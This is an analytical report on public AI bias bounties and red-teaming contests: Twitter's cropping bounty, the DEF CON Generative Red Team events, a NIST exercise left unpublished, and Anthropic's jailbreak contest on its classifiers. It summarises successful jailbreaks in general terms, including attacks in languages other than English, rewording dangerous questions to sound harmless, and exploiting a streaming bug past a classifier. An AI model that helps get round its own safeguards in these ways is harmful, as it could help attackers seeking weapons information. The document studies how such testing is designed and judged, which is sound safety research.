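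Twitter's first reply, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), said the company had tested the program before launch and found no racial or gender bias. The company admitted it should have published those tests and promised to rely less on automatic cropping. *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported that a larger internal study had found bias. The program departed from an even split by 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and by 7% in favour of white women over Black women. By the time Twitter published these results in May 2021, it had concluded that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people" and had started showing ordinary photographs uncropped on phones.

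The contest opened ten weeks later, on 30 July, and lasted a week. Twitter invited people to find harms its own researchers had missed, and re-released the model and the cropping code, which it had made public in May. In its announcement (2021), Twitter called the contest a "one-off challenge" and kept it separate from its security bounty.

Each entrant had to describe a harm, supply code that reproduced it and propose a score using Twitter's rubric. Harms that arose from ordinary photographs earned more points than those that needed a doctored picture. Denigration, stereotyping and under-representation counted for more than damage to someone's reputation or finances. The score then rose with the harm's severity, the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence, among other things.

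The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation that Buolamwini founded, liked much of the rubric but objected to rewarding entries for the number of people affected. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, told Tech Brew for *Behind the scenes* (2021) that this would discourage entrants from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people. If two entries showed equally severe harm, the one about the larger group would score higher. Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, so outsiders could not check how much this rule affected the results.

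Twitter's team first graded the entries, in less than 48 hours, then passed them to four judges. Three came from outside the company: Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, Matt Mitchell of the Ford Foundation and Patrick Hall of the law firm Bnh.ai. The fourth, Peiter Zatko, was Twitter's head of security. Members of the team liked some entries that didn't score highly under the rubric, so they added a category for honourable mentions.

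The $3,500 first prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, who altered faces step by step and showed that the program favoured younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned faces. The second-placed entry, which won $1,000, showed that the program rarely picked out people with white hair, and also examined how it treated people with disabilities in group photographs. The third, which won $500, showed that the program favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Two special prizes of $1,000 went to an entry about lighter-skinned emojis and to one that avoided cropping by adding a border to the picture.

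These findings were new, since Twitter's published study had covered only race and gender. In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril reported that a member of the ethics team said at the awards ceremony that finding them all "would have taken us a year". The prizes totaled only $7,000, which Kayser-Bril put at about two weeks of a software engineer's pay, and about 25 of the entrants got nothing. He also complained that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures, while the algorithms that ordered people's timelines and matched them with advertisements stayed closed.

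After the contest, Twitter promised in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* to use the rubric when it assessed the risks of its own models. It said it was already working towards dropping this kind of cropping, so that decision can't be credited to the contest. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) credits the decision mostly to the publicity around users' own tests, while Gizmodo (2022) credits it to Twitter's researchers. Both can be right, because the users' complaints had prompted the research.

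### Who gets to report, and who gets put right

Madland and the other users who first exposed the cropping problem received no money or recognition from the contest. Many people like them would have struggled to enter it, because an entry required working code and a HackerOne account. Twitter said some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning, but the named winners included a computer scientist, an engineer and a technology company.

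Kenway, François and colleagues make this gap central to their argument in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a 2022 report for the Algorithmic Justice League. They interviewed people who run bounties, reviewed the history of vulnerability disclosure and studied Twitter's contest. They concluded that a bounty for algorithmic harm should bring in community advocates and others from outside computer science, pay them fairly and guarantee some form of public disclosure. A company also needs staff and procedures that can assess a report and act on it, which they call "digestive systems".

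A case from the Netherlands shows why skilled hackers are not enough. Rotterdam used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud, and it singled out young single mothers who spoke little Dutch. Some of them wrongly lost part of their benefits. A hacker with access to the model might have found the pattern and won a prize, but that would not have restored anyone's money. The mothers needed someone to hear their complaints and correct the decisions. They also knew things a hacker would not, such as what the investigations had done to their families.

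But one person's complaint rarely proves that an algorithm is biased. A mother under investigation can't tell whether the city treats other people the same way, so somebody has to collect the complaints and test for a pattern. Bounty hunters can help with this. For this reason, Kenway and colleagues present bounties as one tool among several, alongside protection for researchers who test systems without the owner's consent.

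*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* describes a workshop on queer people's views of these programmes. The workshop's organisers argued that bounties cannot work unless the affected communities own them. Ownership would let a community choose the task and judge the entries, and would remove the conflict of interest in a company examining itself. But it would not give the community access to a closed system or oblige the company to fix anything.

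### Publicity against prize money

On the five questions, the Gender Shades researchers had far more control than Twitter's entrants. The researchers set their own task, judged the results and decided when to publish, while Twitter chose the contest's algorithm, wrote the rubric and picked the judges. Twitter did let entrants publish their findings after a set period without its approval, which was generous compared with the NDAs common in private security bounties. Neither Twitter nor the audited companies had a duty to respond, and they risked only their reputations and some business if they ignored the findings.

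The two cases differ too much to allow a fair comparison between naming companies and paying testers, since the audit examined products that businesses could choose between and the contest examined a free feature of a social network. In both cases, however, publicity came before the main repair. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii released better products after the audit exposed the flaws in their earlier ones, though nobody had offered a prize. Twitter started to retire its cropping program after a public outcry, months before it offered prize money. The contest produced a wider and more detailed list of faults in a program that Twitter was already retiring.

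Twitter gave way even though no rival was in the headlines, so competitors were not essential to this. But they may explain why so few companies have copied its contest. Twitter volunteered for scrutiny, and NBC News ran a headline calling its algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic. Other companies that used similar software and kept quiet got no such headline. Google, for example, sold a comparable cropping tool, which outside researchers examined alongside Twitter's in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. A company that invites scrutiny on its own gets all the bad press, whereas an audit of several companies gives each a chance to look better than the rest.

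Neither approach settles the fourth question, whether the developer has to respond. Globus-Harris and colleagues have proposed building the response into the contest. In their design, an entrant must identify a group that the model serves badly and submit a better model for that group. If the improvement holds up on data the entrant has not seen, an algorithm merges it into the original model. They tried this with 83 students in 36 teams. Under this design, a company can't ignore a valid report, but the design can't repair a bias that comes from missing data, and the company must still agree to take part.

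### When the sponsors leave

Twitter's contest depended on a few people from the start. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability (META) team, had the idea and persuaded the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal. The chief executive, Jack Dorsey, approved it between other meetings. When the legal or security departments raised difficulties, it helped to remind them that Agrawal supported the contest. Chowdhury hoped to turn it into a permanent programme.

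Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On the night of 3 November the company began mass layoffs, and a member of the META team wrote that everyone on it but one person had been dismissed. Twitter did not reply when Gizmodo asked whether its accountability work would continue. The Quint reported that Musk called the cuts unavoidable because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Twitter laid off about half of its workforce, so the dismissals were not necessarily a judgment on the team's work.

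Twitter had not held another public bias bounty by November 2024, when the research for *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* ended. The survey found no other company that had held one on its own AI, although Forrester, a market research firm, had predicted that many large companies would start such programmes in 2022. Chowdhury and her colleagues took the idea to non-profit organisations instead.

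After the team was gone, other researchers could still use its rubric and the winning findings, and nobody could make the evidence of bias secret again. The promise to assess future models was more fragile because it depended on staff whom the new owner had dismissed. Twitter's change of owner thus removed the people looking for faults, whereas a change of chief executive at Uber had brought a hidden breach to light. Because Twitter had made its promise in a blog post, no customer or regulator had a contract or a rule with which to enforce it.

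## The DEF CON contests of 2023 and 2024 and a government test left unpublished

Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's contest, co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. In August 2023 it helped run the Generative Red Team challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, together with the advocacy group SeedAI and AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. The challenge had the White House's support and was much larger than Twitter's contest, which had opened only one minor program to outsiders. It let outsiders attack large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from eight developers.

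### Eight models without names

AI companies nearly stayed out of the 2023 contest. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, a few had shown interest in 2022 but lost it after ChatGPT came out that November and people posted many of its failures online. The organisers' friends inside the companies understood the idea, but the lawyers and communications staff did not. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel. A trial with students in March revived the companies' interest, as did the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helped design the challenge. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI all supplied models.

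In return, the organisers agreed to keep the models anonymous and to wait six months before disclosing what people found.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 tasks, such as making a model get a sum wrong or insist that an invented mountain range exists. Independent judges awarded the points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. The companies did not judge the attempts, but Chowdhury said they had helped design the tasks, in equal partnership with Humane Intelligence, the White House and civil society groups.

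Mislove (2023), in the White House post *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called this kind of testing "a key method for increasing transparency and accountability for AI companies". The organisers delivered some transparency by publishing a report and releasing the conversations as a dataset. They had planned the report for February 2024, and it was out by 3 April, when the magazine Foreign Policy covered it in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). The report's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), includes some useful findings, such as that the most successful attacks looked much like ordinary use and that a user who spoke with authority could get a model to agree with something false.

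But the organisers did not label the conversations by company, so readers could not tell whose model had done what. An average over all eight doesn't help much. Suppose testers attacked each model equally often and succeeded 20% of the time overall. Every model might have failed 20% of the time, or seven might have failed 10% of the time and one 90%:

(7 × 0.10 + 0.90) / 8 = 0.20.

Gender Shades had worked by letting customers compare named products, which the 2023 agreement ruled out. The models were also not comparable, since some companies had supplied research versions with little safety training and others had supplied complete systems with extra filters.

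The organisers gave the companies the data to help them improve their models. Neither the report's summary nor AI Village's retrospective names a change that any company made. This is weak evidence that the companies changed nothing, because AI Village was writing only months after the event and a company may have fixed something without announcing it. But with the names removed, outsiders could not ask a particular company what it had done. Some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, and the organisers sent it to all their partners for review before publication, although the authors described their analysis as independent.

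*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, asks whether the public in such exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". In 2023 the public was mostly a resource, because the companies received thousands of attempts to break their models and had no obligation to reply to anyone.

### A flaw as a broken public claim

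AI Village changed almost everything about the contest for Generative Red Team 2, held at DEF CON in August 2024. Participants had one target, which they knew to be OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. According to the fullest account, *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports over two days, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

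Participants had to show that OLMo did not match its model card, a document in which a developer states what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers counted behaviour as a flaw if it fell outside the purpose and scope stated there. An accepted report was supposed to lead to a change in the card.

Testing a document makes sense because a language model's faults are hard to identify without knowing what its developer promised. In ordinary software security, people can usually recognise a fault without that information, because no program is meant to give its passwords to a stranger. But a language model's answers vary, and some of them will always be wrong. McGregor and colleagues give the example of two court cases in which lawyers filed briefs citing precedents that a chatbot had invented, though nobody had attacked it. Whether the chatbot was defective or just showing its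 normal error rate depends on what its developer had led people to expect. If the developer has never said what the model is for, nobody can show that it fails at that purpose.

One claim on OLMo's card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes it in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. A single offensive answer does not contradict this claim, which allows for five in every 100. If the model fails exactly 5% of the time and its answers are independent, the chance that 100 such questions produce at least one failure is

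1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994.

A tester who asks 100 questions is thus almost certain to find something shocking even in a model that performs as its card claims. But such a model would produce 12 or more failures by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so a tester who found 12 would have a good case that the claim was wrong, provided the questions were a fair sample of the kind described on the card.

This way of defining a flaw gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible, since nobody can report a violation of a claim the developer never made. The organisers avoided the problem by writing a card with deliberately unachievable claims, including that OLMo supported all the common uses of a language model. They then opened the event by telling a packed room of hackers that nobody there would find anything wrong. A company would not write such a card for a product it sells, because of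 the legal risk. Outside a contest, somebody would have to make developers state claims specific enough to test.

### Judges from the developer's own side

Participants received a rubric under which judges would assess whether a reported problem was important, whether evidence supported it, and whether it violated the model's documentation.

Most of the people who judged whether OLMo had failed were also responsible for its safety. They worked for Ai2 and for the UL Research Institutes, whose Digital Safety Research Institute had recently announced a partnership with Ai2 to test OLMo (UL Research Institutes, *Truly Open Large Language Model Safety Partnership Launches*). But AI Village had promised independent experts if a participant disputed a rejection, and volunteers took the participants' side in discussions with the panel. Staff of the two institutes also wrote much of the contest's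 history. *To Err is AI* has 13 authors, nine of whom worked for the institutes.

The panel members were generous, by their own account and that of the winners. They explained to one participant after another what a better report would need. But Ai2 had volunteered, had no sales at stake and publishes far more about its models than most developers do. The panel was also partly acting. It described its role in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* as assuming "the identity of a company" that has to decide about reported flaws. A company about to launch a product might have been less patient.

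The panel changed the rules while people were competing. Most early reports contained a single prompt that had produced something harmful, which might show a general weakness or might be luck. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, after half a day the judges raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, for reports that showed where the card needed changing, and added a $50 tier for a single valid prompt. Hackers soon realised that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and 200 of those would have emptied the prize fund. At the end of the first day the panel therefore stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks, so anyone with a jailbreak had to demonstrate a general failure and compete for the $500.

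Both changes affected Dustin Farley, a security engineer. The panel first rejected his single-prompt reports, then paid for some of them, then declared such reports ineligible. He was frustrated, but he kept talking to the judges and learned to test at least 100 different prompts before making a claim. He won $2,350 in total, from two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend that developers reward small findings but cap them.

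Few reports met the higher standard. Even if all $7,400 had gone to $500 bounties, only 14 of the 200 reports could have earned one.

These changes were sensible, and the panel explained them. They also show how much power a developer has when it judges its own contest, since the panel decided overnight that the most common kind of report could no longer earn a small bounty. Another new rule required submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. Shea-Blymyer had earned his first bounty with a jailbreak that mixed languages. A model used around the world can fail in any language, so this rule excluded a real weakness because of who was on the panel.

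### A record of every prompt

Testers can report their results as selectively as developers can. If a model fails 5% of the time, 400 questions will produce about 20 failures. A tester can submit only those 20 and claim that the model fails every time.

The 2024 organisers guarded against this by recording every prompt and response on the event's platform. Judges could look up how many attempts lay behind a claim, and in spot checks they found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. Such a log also protects honest testers, because a developer can't deny that its model gave a particular answer. The 2024 log could miss attempts, however, because anybody can download OLMo, search for failures at home and enter only the successful prompts at the event. A complete log would be harder to get around for a closed model that people can reach only through the developer's servers, but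 the developer would keep the log.

AI Village promised to publish all the reports, appeals and model responses soon after the event. McGregor and colleagues also link to the starting version of the card and a full list of its changes. Outsiders can therefore compare Ai2's claims before and after the event, which nobody could do for the eight companies of 2023.

### The guard model's setting

Ai2 had paired OLMo with WildGuard, a separate model that checks for harmful requests and answers. Most reports concerned this filtering. While reviewing them, the judges discovered that the event's setup was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged something, the system sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, instead of blocking the answer. A guaranteed refusal would have stopped more of the jailbreaks.

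Nobody had told the participants about this setting, and the judges had not known its effect. Many of the reports were therefore evidence about one way of connecting two models more than about either model in general. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document the performance of the whole system, because small changes in how the parts fit together can make a safe product unsafe.

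The same point applies to any contest on a commercial chatbot. If contestants break the chatbot, the company can reply that the contest version had weaker filters than the one customers use. If nobody breaks it, outsiders can't rule out that the company tightened the filters for the contest, even if that made the chatbot refuse many harmless questions. Either way, outsiders need to know which configuration was attacked and whether customers got the same one.

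### Changing the card or changing the model

Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report after switching from attacking the model to looking for faults in its model card. The card listed common uses as supported and did not exclude legal advice. He asked OLMo to help with laws that don't exist, and it summarised them. The judges told him his eight prompts were promising but they wanted 20, so he wrote 12 more. Ai2 then added a warning to the card that OLMo may give professional advice by accident and is no substitute for a qualified professional.

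McGregor and colleagues write that this "substantially reduces the likelihood" that responsible users will repeat the mistake of the lawyers who cited invented precedents. That seems optimistic, because they offer no evidence about how many users read model cards, and OLMo would still have summarised laws that do not exist. Ai2 already knew about the danger, since another of its documents, which the participants had not seen, ruled out legal advice. The winning report therefore exposed a contradiction between two documents more than an unknown hazard.

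If a flaw is a broken claim, a developer can always remove the flaw by weakening the claim, for example by promising to refuse 90% of toxic questions instead of 95%. This has some value, because a customer who needs 95% then knows to look elsewhere. But a developer could answer every report this way and never improve its model. Ai2 did expect the event to lead to better models. The hackers had found jailbreaks its safety programme had not accounted for, and McGregor and colleagues say the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard will benefit.

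McGregor and colleagues also suggest a stricter kind of card that lists the uses for which the developer has evidence of safety and treats all others as unsupported. They think the best answer is probably a mixture of this and current practice, in which developers tend to advertise a model as general-purpose and exclude uses one at a time as each proves dangerous. A list of approved uses would require developers to show that a use is safe, whereas in 2024 a hacker had to spend a weekend showing that OLMo should not be used for legal advice.

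### Who is qualified to judge

A report in this format is a small scientific argument, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging one to peer review. The panel had 200 reports to judge, so it made quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. It sent most back after the quick checks, usually because they demonstrated a kind of failure that was already known.

Even the full reviews involved a lot of opinion. Some answers were harmful only if the user meant harm, and a picture of a religious figure can be forbidden in one culture and celebrated in another. AI Village had met this problem the year before at a trial event at Howard University, where its organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several entries. In 2024 the panel could consult legal experts on the spot, and its members looked up whether particular chemicals were dangerous. McGregor and colleagues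 suspect that the panel coped partly because the hackers were so alike. The general public would send in more varied complaints, and judging them would require a wider range of experts.

They advise an organisation that cannot judge reports about some use of its model to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This is one of the paper's most expensive recommendations for a company. A developer that sells a chatbot for medical questions would have to employ people who can tell whether a medical complaint is right, or stop selling the chatbot for that purpose.

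McGregor and colleagues also recommend new tools. They think the most valuable would be a way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, which participants lacked. They want a public list of successful reports, to show newcomers what a good one looks like, and ultimately a shared database of flaws across the industry. They also favour a reputation system that filters reports by the sender's past success. This would save the judges time but work against first-time reporters, including people like the mothers in Rotterdam.

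### The exercise at Arlington

Two months after the second DEF CON event, Humane Intelligence ran another test, this time with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the first round, held online, and tried to make AI applications give harmful meal advice, plan impossible journeys or reveal the endings of television programmes. The organisers then invited the 30 highest scorers to a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024, where they attacked four systems that their owners had submitted.

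Wired reported on the second phase in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises the story. Testers targeted Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, a video avatar generator from Synthesia and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. In two days they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in certain languages other than English, a kind of failure that the English-only rule in Las Vegas had excluded. Other systems disclosed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. The testers also tried out NIST's own list of AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to use.

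They wrote a report, but NIST did not publish it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected that the reason was the administration's hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The political explanation is plausible, but it rests on unnamed sources and may not be the whole story. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. In July 2025 the new administration's own AI plan called for this kind of testing.

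A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report "was never published", and gave the date as January 2025. That October, Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise's design without listing its findings and called NIST "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The following month, NIST published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), but it covers the pilot with the meal plans and television spoilers. NIST (2025) labels the applications A, B and C in its results. The Arlington report is not known to have been released since.

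The companies' representatives attended the exercise and could have started on repairs the next day, but the public learned about the findings ten months later, from a journalist. Outsiders could not check whether the companies had fixed any of the 139 weaknesses, or ask why they hadn't.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that working with a public body makes such tests serve the public interest better. The Arlington test does little to support this, because the public body withheld the results. Another part of the US government, the Government Accountability Office, did publish the results of a similar test in November 2026. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that the office's investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. The office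 works for Congress, while NIST answers to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. The Arlington organisers could have protected their findings from a change of government by agreeing on a publication date with NIST and the four companies before testing began, and by keeping the right to publish the findings themselves if NIST missed the date.

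## Anthropic's public jailbreak contest of February 2025

NIST never released the Arlington report, but Anthropic published the results of its public contest three days after it ended. When the contest opened, the company had promised to announce any successful jailbreaks in the same post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Readers therefore knew that a test was under way and could expect to hear the outcome, good or bad, although Anthropic alone decided what counted as a bad outcome.

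The contest tested classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' questions and a model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic trained them on examples that its own models wrote from a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. The classifiers were meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons, whereas an ordinary jailbreak might work on only one.

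### Two months in private, then a week in public

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a private bounty, announced in summer 2024 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the post, about 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, mostly those whose applications Claude 3 Opus had scored highly for effort, skill and ethics. The 183 active participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000.

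The testers sent in 113 reports over two months. None described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic described this as more than 3,000 hours of work without a universal jailbreak. That figure was cautious, since Sharma and colleagues' best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. However, their estimate relied partly on testers' own reports of their time, which may be too high. The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict to sell.

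The public contest ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money until 5 February, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Four entrants cleared all eight levels, the first on the sixth day. Anthropic ruled that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak, and that Hunter Senft-Grupp's was borderline. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two, Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana, had combined several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to all four, including two who had won neither of the advertised prizes.

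Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the 339 were the people who got past the first question. The number who failed that question is not public, but including them would probably put the share of entrants who cleared the contest below four in 339.

### The company as examiner

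Anthropic wrote the questions, decided what counted as a "universal" jailbreak and judged the entries. Its own model, Claude, graded the answers by checking how many details each shared with answers from a model without safeguards.

The pass marks varied in strictness. Questions 2 and 6 both required 4 points, but the unguarded model averaged 4.4 on question 2 and 9.6 on question 6. An answer therefore needed about nine-tenths of the usual detail to pass question 2 and only about four-tenths to pass question 6.

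Claude also made grading mistakes, which Anthropic published. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for question 4, presumably because the answers looked dangerous. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if Claude had graded them again. Most of the affected entrants resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the work of the two people who had passed question 7 but not question 8. These errors seem too small to have changed the result, though only Anthropic has the records needed to check.

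Grading errors could also make the classifiers look worse than they were. In many of the best-scoring reports from the private bounty, participants had reworded a question until it sounded innocent, or drawn out a very long answer that happened to mention enough of the right details. Sharma and colleagues judged many of the resulting answers much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied.

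It was harder to decide which jailbreaks were universal. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later the company recognised one. It called Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline because the method needed parts of the answer to the last question as input, and substantial changes for some of the other questions. These distinctions are sensible, but a slightly stricter judge might have called the winning entry borderline too. Anthropic could then have announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even though four entrants had answers to every question. Its decision to rule against itself is good evidence of honesty, but it isn't evidence of how a company would rule with a product launch at stake.

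The definition of a universal jailbreak has varied. Sharma and colleagues define it as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field, but their test required all ten. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, cites the same definition as "a majority". The research non-profit FAR.AI requires success on more than three-quarters of requests (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). In the private bounty, testers submitted nine reports with answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the usual detail. The testers therefore found no universal jailbreaks if all ten answers are required, but at least nine if a majority at that level of detail is enough.

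Sharma and colleagues also excluded a report of a jailbreak that at first seemed to have succeeded on all ten questions. The jailbreak exploited an engineering mistake that let the system briefly keep sending text after a classifier flagged it. The exclusion makes sense in a study of how well classifiers recognise danger, and the paper discloses it. But an attacker could exploit either kind of failure. By May 2025 Anthropic had accepted this, and its safeguards report counts jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

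### Should a partial break count?

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) responded on the day the public contest opened with a blog note, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps" in the protection.

The best reply starts from what an attacker would need. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists and concluded, in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that making such weapons is a long process that requires skill and often fails. Most of the danger would therefore come from a model that helps an amateur again and again, over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a rough model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the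 steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006,

or less than 1%. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic stated openly that the model's new protections did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic also paid for partial jailbreaks. Nearly all of the $95,000 it paid out in the private bounty went to reports of jailbreaks that got answers to only some of the questions. It published how many questions were answered in each case, so Willison or anyone else can apply a different standard to the results.

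But the reply assumes that attackers work alone. Four reports answered even the hardest of the ten questions in half the usual detail, and more than 30 answered the easiest. Together, the testers answered all ten, although some answers were probably of little use. The steps of a real project also differ in importance. Anthropic notes that there are often one or more bottlenecks, and a jailbreak that solved only the bottleneck could be more useful to an attacker than one that solved everything else.

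In its safeguards report, Anthropic concedes that it offers less protection against threats that require only a little guidance. It considers these threats less likely, but keeps the details of its threat analysis internal, reasonably, to avoid giving people harmful ideas. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company's judgment that universal jailbreaks are the right thing to measure.

### What 3,000 clean hours prove

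Anthropic described its prototype as "robust to thousands of hours of human red teaming". A simple calculation shows how much a reader can infer from that claim.

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To get a 95% upper limit on the rate, we look for the λ that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

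e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

With T = 3,000 hours, the upper limit is one find per 1,000 hours. The clean result rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At the limit, 100 people each attacking the system for 40 hours a week would find about four universal jailbreaks a week.

Participants in the public contest spent about 3,700 hours in total, so the private result allowed for up to 3.7 finds on average. The contest produced one, or two with the borderline case, so its result was unsurprising. If the true rate was one find per 3,700 hours, the probability that the private bounty would find nothing in 3,000 hours was e^(−3000/3700), or about 44%. If its testers worked 4,720 hours, the probability was still about 28%. The private bounty thus had a good chance of finding nothing in two months, even though a crowd could break the system in a week.

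The two groups differed somewhat in skill, incentives and the system they attacked, which weakens this comparison. Anthropic had selected the private testers, while the public contest was open to all. Private testers earned money for partial success, whereas public entrants competed for two prizes that Anthropic added after the first two days. The classifiers in the public contest covered only chemical weapons, unlike those in the private programme. Public entrants could also use an automatic grader to find out whether each answer was good enough, while private testers got one retry per report for most of the programme. Anthropic rightly points out that a real attacker would have no such help.

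The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. Anthropic estimates that the four successful entrants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. In the private bounty, 3,000 hours averages about 16 for each of the 183 people, or 26 with the higher estimate. Some people certainly worked much longer than others, but many may have stopped before they had a realistic chance of succeeding. Sixty people who spend 50 hours each are probably a harder test than 300 people who spend ten, though both total 3,000 hours.

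### From a contest to the case for a launch

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules about which safeguards a model needs before release. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard applies to models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, Anthropic opened another invitation-only bounty to test unreleased classifiers built to meet this standard. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (Anthropic, 2025). The bounty closed on 18 May, and four days later the company launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

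Anthropic used the February contest to help make the case for that launch, citing the finishers' times in the safeguards report as evidence that universal jailbreaks take skilled people a lot of work. The four successes were more useful for this purpose than none would have been, because they show roughly how hard the system is to break rather than only a minimum difficulty.

Anthropic acknowledged two weaknesses in this evidence. The classifiers in the released product would be smaller than those in the contest and would refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to break. The contest questions were also about chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones.

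The report was vaguer about the May bounty, saying only that the bounty and other testing had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that Anthropic had remedies for all of them. Cunningham and colleagues published a number in January 2026, for classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, apparently the system from the May bounty. Testers had found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, meaning that each got answers to at least six of eight questions at half the usual detail. Four got answers to all eight. If these are the results of the May bounty, Anthropic launched Opus 4 knowing of four jailbreaks that met its test for universality, and outsiders learned the number eight months later.

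The launch may still have been reasonable. Anthropic could repair its classifiers quickly by generating many variations of a reported attack and training on them. In one test, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took less than an hour, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic also gave one jailbreak to people with scientific training but no biology experience, and they planned no better than a group who had only the internet. But each group had only eight people, and Anthropic warned against assuming that the result would hold for other jailbreaks.

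### Newer classifiers, quieter testers

In the January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of classifiers by the number of high-risk jailbreaks that testers found per message sent.

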